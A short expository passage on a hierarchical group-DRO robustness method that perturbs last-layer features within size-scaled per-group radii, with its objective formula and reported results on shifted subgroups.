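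Jo and colleagues allow for two levels of uncertainty, which is why they call their set of possible test distributions hierarchical. The first level is the mixture of groups, as in group DRO. The second is a limited change within each group:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g\,\mathbb{E}_{P_g}\Big[\max_{\|z'-z(x)\|\le\varepsilon_g}\mathcal{L}\big(h_\theta(z'),y\big)\Big], \qquad \varepsilon_g = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}.$$

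Here $z(x)$ holds the values in the network's last hidden layer, $h_\theta$ is the final layer that turns them into a prediction, and $n_g$ is the number of training pictures in the group. Training moves these hidden values a short way in the direction that raises the loss. The limit on this move is larger for small groups, because a few pictures represent the whole group poorly. For a group of 100 pictures, the limit is ten times that for a group of 10,000.

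The method still lost 18 points on the shifted blond men, so the allowance covered only part of the change. On the original data it did about as well as group DRO, so the extra protection barely reduced performance there. Corruption families can change in the same way, for example when a network is trained on synthetic fog and tested on real fog.
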